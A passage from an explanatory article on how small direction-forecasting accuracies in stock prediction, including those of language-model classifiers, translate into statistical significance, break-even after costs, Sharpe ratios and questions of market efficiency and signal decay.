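| 53% | 2,200 | 9 |
| 54% | 1,200 | 5 |
| 55% | 780 | 3 |

Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. With only one year of daily forecasts, a classifier with a true accuracy of 53% would have to score at least 56.2% to pass the significance test, which would happen about one time in six. Every significant result would therefore overstate the classifier's true accuracy. If researchers mostly publish significant results from short tests, the published accuracies will be too high even without leakage.

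Testing many stocks at once shortens the test period, but not in proportion to the number of stocks, because stocks move together. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed for StockNet, one day provides the equivalent of at most ten independent cases, so 2,200 independent cases would take at least 220 trading days. The benchmark also has to be the accuracy expected without skill, which can be above 50%.

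The newswire test easily meets this standard. Over 16 years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, so the test's ratio of 4.21 is about 17 standard errors above zero. The version weighted by company size has a ratio of 1.24, which is about five standard errors above zero.

### What accuracy implies about correlation

An accuracy can also be converted into a correlation between forecasts and returns. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the formula for the agreement of overlapping labels applies again:

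$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At 53% accuracy, *r* = sin(0.03π), or about 0.094. The square of this correlation is the share of the variance in returns that the forecast explains, which is 0.9%. The share is 0.1% at 51% accuracy and 2.4% at 55%, so more than 97% of the variance is unexplained across this range.

In recent tests, language models mostly score in or below this range. Xue and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 was right about 54% of the time. In *From Financial Sentiment Classification to Return Predictability*, Luo (2026) trained language models to classify the sentiment of financial text, then compared the models' scores with later returns. Among seven models, the highest average rank correlation with one-day returns was 0.0143, equivalent to an accuracy of about 50.5%. None of the 28 combinations of model and horizon was statistically significant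 after correction for the number of tests.

By the same formula, 80% accuracy would require a correlation of 0.81 and would explain about 65% of the variance. That is implausible for share prices, yet similar accuracies are still reported. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models tools for looking up past prices and news and asked them to forecast returns over 1 to 126 trading days. Direction accuracy was 78.2% for GPT-5.6, 79.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 81.6% for GLM-5.3.

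However, Guo and colleagues kept only the cases in which the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. The test is therefore useful for comparing models, but the accuracies do not apply to stocks in general. Even a simple rule that follows recent price trends was right 60% of the time. On the paper's combined score for direction and size, it scored 42.5 on the selected cases from the latest period and 28.3 on all candidates from that period.

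Memory may also have contributed, because all three commercial models came out after the test period began in May 2025 and their training data could include some of the outcomes. Their combined scores fell by about 15 to 45 points between the first and last test periods, while the trend rule's score stayed about the same. In the last period, all three scored below the trend rule.

### The accuracy needed to break even

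Suppose a trader bets the same amount each time, and the classifier is no more likely to be right about large moves than small ones. If the average absolute move is *m*, the average gain per trade is

$$a \times m - (1-a) \times m = (2a-1)\,m$$

With an accuracy of 53% and an average move of 0.8%, this is 0.06 × 80, or 4.8 basis points. If buying and later selling costs 10 basis points, the trader loses 5.2 on an average trade. The break-even accuracy for a cost of *c* is

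$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2m}$$

which gives 56.25% in this case. If daily price changes are independent, the average move grows with the square root of the holding period, and the break-even accuracy falls:

| Holding period | Average move | Cost of 5 bp | Cost of 10 bp | Cost of 20 bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| 5 days | 1.8% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 21 days | 3.7% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 52.7% |

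This helps only if the signal lasts. If all the predictable movement comes on the first day, the gain is still 4.8 basis points after five days, and the accuracy over five days is only 51.3%. A longer-lasting signal, like the one in the Reuters articles, can spread the same cost over more predictable movement.

Assuming that accuracy does not depend on the size of the move probably understates the average gain. Under the normal distribution used for the correlation, forecasts are right more often when the move is large, and the average gain is *r* × *m*. At 53% accuracy, this raises the gain from 4.8 to 7.5 basis points. The break-even accuracy at a cost of 10 basis points falls from 56.25% to 54.0%. A trader could do better by acting only on the strongest forecasts, as Ke and colleagues did by choosing 100 stocks a day from more than 900 with news.

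The first formula also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy behind their results. Each of the 100 positions earned about 16 basis points a day before costs. If the stocks typically moved by 2 to 3% a day, an accuracy of 53 to 54% would be enough to produce that return.

### How many small bets raise the Sharpe ratio

For normally distributed returns, the average absolute move is √(2/π), or about 80%, of the standard deviation. An average move of 0.8% therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0%. The classifier with 53% accuracy gains 0.048% a day on average, so its daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.048. Over 252 trading days, the average gain grows by a factor of 252 and the standard deviation by √252, so the yearly ratio is

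$$\text{Sharpe} \approx (2a-1) \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{252} \approx 12.7\,(2a-1)$$

At 53% accuracy, the annualized Sharpe ratio is 0.76 before costs. In Pav's simulation, it is more than eight at the 86.7% accuracy reported in the Twitter-mood paper. The size of the average move doesn't change the ratio, because it affects the gain and the risk equally.

With *N* bets of equal size each day, and a correlation of ρ between the gains on any two of them, the ratio is multiplied by

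$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}}$$

| Bets per day | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A hundred bets with a correlation of about 0.02 between them would give the newswire strategy's ratio of 4.21 from an accuracy of only 53%. Buying 50 stocks and shorting 50 others keeps the correlation low because market-wide gains and losses largely cancel. If the correlation is 0.1, however, going from 100 bets to 1,000 barely raises the ratio. If the average trade loses money after costs, more bets only make a loss more certain.

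Didisheim and colleagues measured how the number of companies affects the Sharpe ratio by drawing random sets of companies. The average ratio was 0.5 with 300 companies and 3.1 with 2,500. Large companies alone (832 on average) had a ratio of 1.4, close to the 1.5 for random sets of that size. They conclude from this that the market misprices news about large and small companies to a similar degree.

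That conclusion goes a little too far. Going from 300 to 2,500 independent bets would multiply the ratio by √(2,500/300), or 2.9, but it rose about sixfold. The researchers retrained the strategy on each set of companies, so the larger sets also provided more training data. In the newswire study, the average return on the first day was four times as high for small companies as for large ones. Diversification cannot explain that difference, because it lowers risk without changing the average return.

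### An accurate rule that loses money

Direction accuracy counts a small gain and a large loss equally. Imagine a rule that gains 0.7% on 55% of days, loses 0.7% on 44% and loses 9% on the remaining 1%. Its average daily return is

$$0.55 \times 0.7\% - 0.44 \times 0.7\% - 0.01 \times 9\% = -0.013\%$$

The rule is right 55% of the time but loses money even before costs. A short test could easily miss this. In 60 trading days, there is a 55% chance that none of the large losses occurs, and the rule would then appear to earn about 0.08% a day. Conversely, a rule that is right less than half the time can make money if its gains are larger than its losses.

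The size of the bets also matters. In the experiment Zhang and Zhang describe, which used next-day front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, the participants as a group were right slightly more than half the time, but 16% of them lost everything. An edge that small cannot protect someone who bets too much on a few forecasts.

### Does a small edge refute market efficiency?

In their 2004 article *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting*, Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger define efficiency relative to the information available, the forecasting models available, and the technology for choosing among those models. A market is efficient in this sense if nobody can use them to earn a profit after allowing for trading costs and risk. An accuracy of 53% is compatible with efficiency if trading costs use up the gain.

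Their definition also matters for backtests. A model invented in 2024 may find a pattern in news from 1996, but no investor in 1996 could have used that model. The Reuters result therefore shows that the news contained information not yet reflected in prices, but not that investors at the time could have exploited it. This objection holds even if the language model is trained only on text available at the time, because its design is still recent. The objection is weaker for the newswire study. Ke and colleagues first issued their paper in 2019, near the end of the test period, but the method uses standard statistics and runs on a laptop, so an investment firm could have built something similar earlier.

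A profit after costs does not prove that the market is inefficient, because it might be a fair reward for risk. To call a return too high, a researcher needs a model of how much investors should earn for the risk they took. Every test of market efficiency therefore also tests that model, and a failed test could mean that the market is inefficient, the model is wrong, or both. The economist Eugene Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem.

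Known risks explain little of either result. Standard risk factors accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the newswire strategy's returns and almost none of its average return. The strategy also gained during the financial crisis, when a strategy that earns its return by bearing risk would normally have lost money. An unknown risk could explain the daily strategy's returns only if it rose after good news and disappeared within a day for large companies and three days for small ones, which is hard to believe. A risk that lasts for 18 months is more plausible.

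### Predictable direction without predictable returns

Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold showed in 2006 that the direction of returns can be predictable even when their average is not. Suppose a share index has the same expected return, μ, every day, but its volatility, σ, changes. If returns are normally distributed, the probability of a rise is

$$P(\text{up}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

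where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an expected return of 0.04% a day, the probability is 53.2% on a calm day with a volatility of 0.5%, and 50.8% on a turbulent day with a volatility of 2%. Volatility is fairly easy to forecast, because turbulent days tend to follow one another, so the probability of a rise is predictable too.

A classifier could pick this up from the news, since words about a crisis are a sign of high volatility. Suppose half the days are calm, and the model predicts "up" on calm days and "down" on turbulent ones. It will be right 51.2% of the time, with an MCC of about 0.02. But a trader who follows it earns an average of 0.04% on calm days and loses an average of 0.04% on turbulent days, so the overall profit is zero even before trading costs. A trader who always predicted "up" would be right 52.0% of the time and earn an average of 0.04% a day.

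Christoffersen and Diebold expected the effect to be strongest at horizons of a few months. They expected it to be weak for daily returns, because the expected return over one day is tiny compared with the volatility, and for yearly returns, because calm and turbulent periods average out over a year. The effect could therefore explain some of the smallest edges in forecasts of a whole index, but not the profits of the newswire strategy, which held equal amounts long and short.

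### The case for real mispricing

The newswire results are consistent with investors taking time to react to news. Prices keep moving in the direction of their first response, and they take longest to adjust for small and volatile companies, whose news is harder to interpret and attracts less attention. Li describes a related strategy that needs no text model. It predicts a share's price movement over the next five days from the part of its price change that coincides with news about the company. From 2000 to 2019, the strategy returned 34% a year with equal weights and 25% with stocks weighted by company size, so the effect was not confined to small companies. Li, a co-author of that study, adds that the strategy remains profitable after trading costs.

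To find out which kinds of news the market misjudges, Didisheim and colleagues sorted the content of the articles into 5,000 topics and compared each topic's first effect on prices with price movements over the next month. For 61% of the topics, prices continued in the same direction, as they would if investors had reacted too little. This was more common for negative news and for news full of numbers, such as forecasts of earnings per share. Prices were more likely to reverse after vague statements and heavily covered events. These patterns match earlier theories of investor behaviour, but together they explain only 4% of the differences between topics.

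If prices are slow to adjust, the costs already described are one reason traders don't correct them. Another is that shares in small companies can be expensive or impossible to borrow for a short sale. In the newswire study, the differences between small and large companies, and between volatile and stable ones, were largest on the short side. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1997 that professional traders mostly invest other people's money. If a mispricing grows before it disappears, their clients may withdraw funds and force them to sell at a loss.

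Limits on trading can therefore leave a price wrong without giving anyone an easy profit. Such a market may still be efficient by Timmermann and Granger's definition, but someone who sells a small company's shares the morning after good news gets too little for them.

The errors in share prices are also small compared with the information they reflect correctly. In a study reported by Alpha Architect (2026), four BlackRock researchers argue that share prices still forecast companies' fundamentals and that markets are far more efficient than many people think. This is compatible with the newswire results, because a share price can be a good guide to a company's prospects and still take a day or two to move the last few tenths of a percent.

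### Signals weaken after publication

Comparing a signal's performance on new data before and after publication helps to distinguish the explanations. If the original result was luck, the signal should fail on new data even before publication. If it was mispricing, the signal should weaken once more people trade on it. If it was a reward for risk, publication should make little difference, because the risk remains.

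David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff made this comparison in 2016 for 97 published predictors of stock returns. Returns were 26% lower in the period after each original sample but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop is an upper estimate of how much luck and selection had inflated the original results. The further drop suggests that investors learned from the papers. The signals did not disappear, and returns stayed higher for predictors concentrated in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, as expected if limits on trading keep investors from fully exploiting them.

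News signals show some of the same pattern. Ke and colleagues also tested scores from RavenPack, which sells sentiment data based on the same newswires. The strategy based on those scores earned noticeably less after 2008, especially from the middle of 2014. By then, according to industry anecdotes, many more financial firms subscribed to RavenPack. Returns from the researchers' own scores, which nobody else had, were generally stable.

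In the Reuters data, the Sharpe ratio, measured over the previous five years, fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 by the end of 2022. Didisheim and colleagues suggest that investment firms began using language models to read the news after 2018, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the strategy does not appear to decay. The cause of the fall is uncertain, as is the cause of the similar decline in the strategy based on ChatGPT's answers. The newswire test ended in April 2020, so it provides little evidence on whether its signal weakened once others could copy the method.
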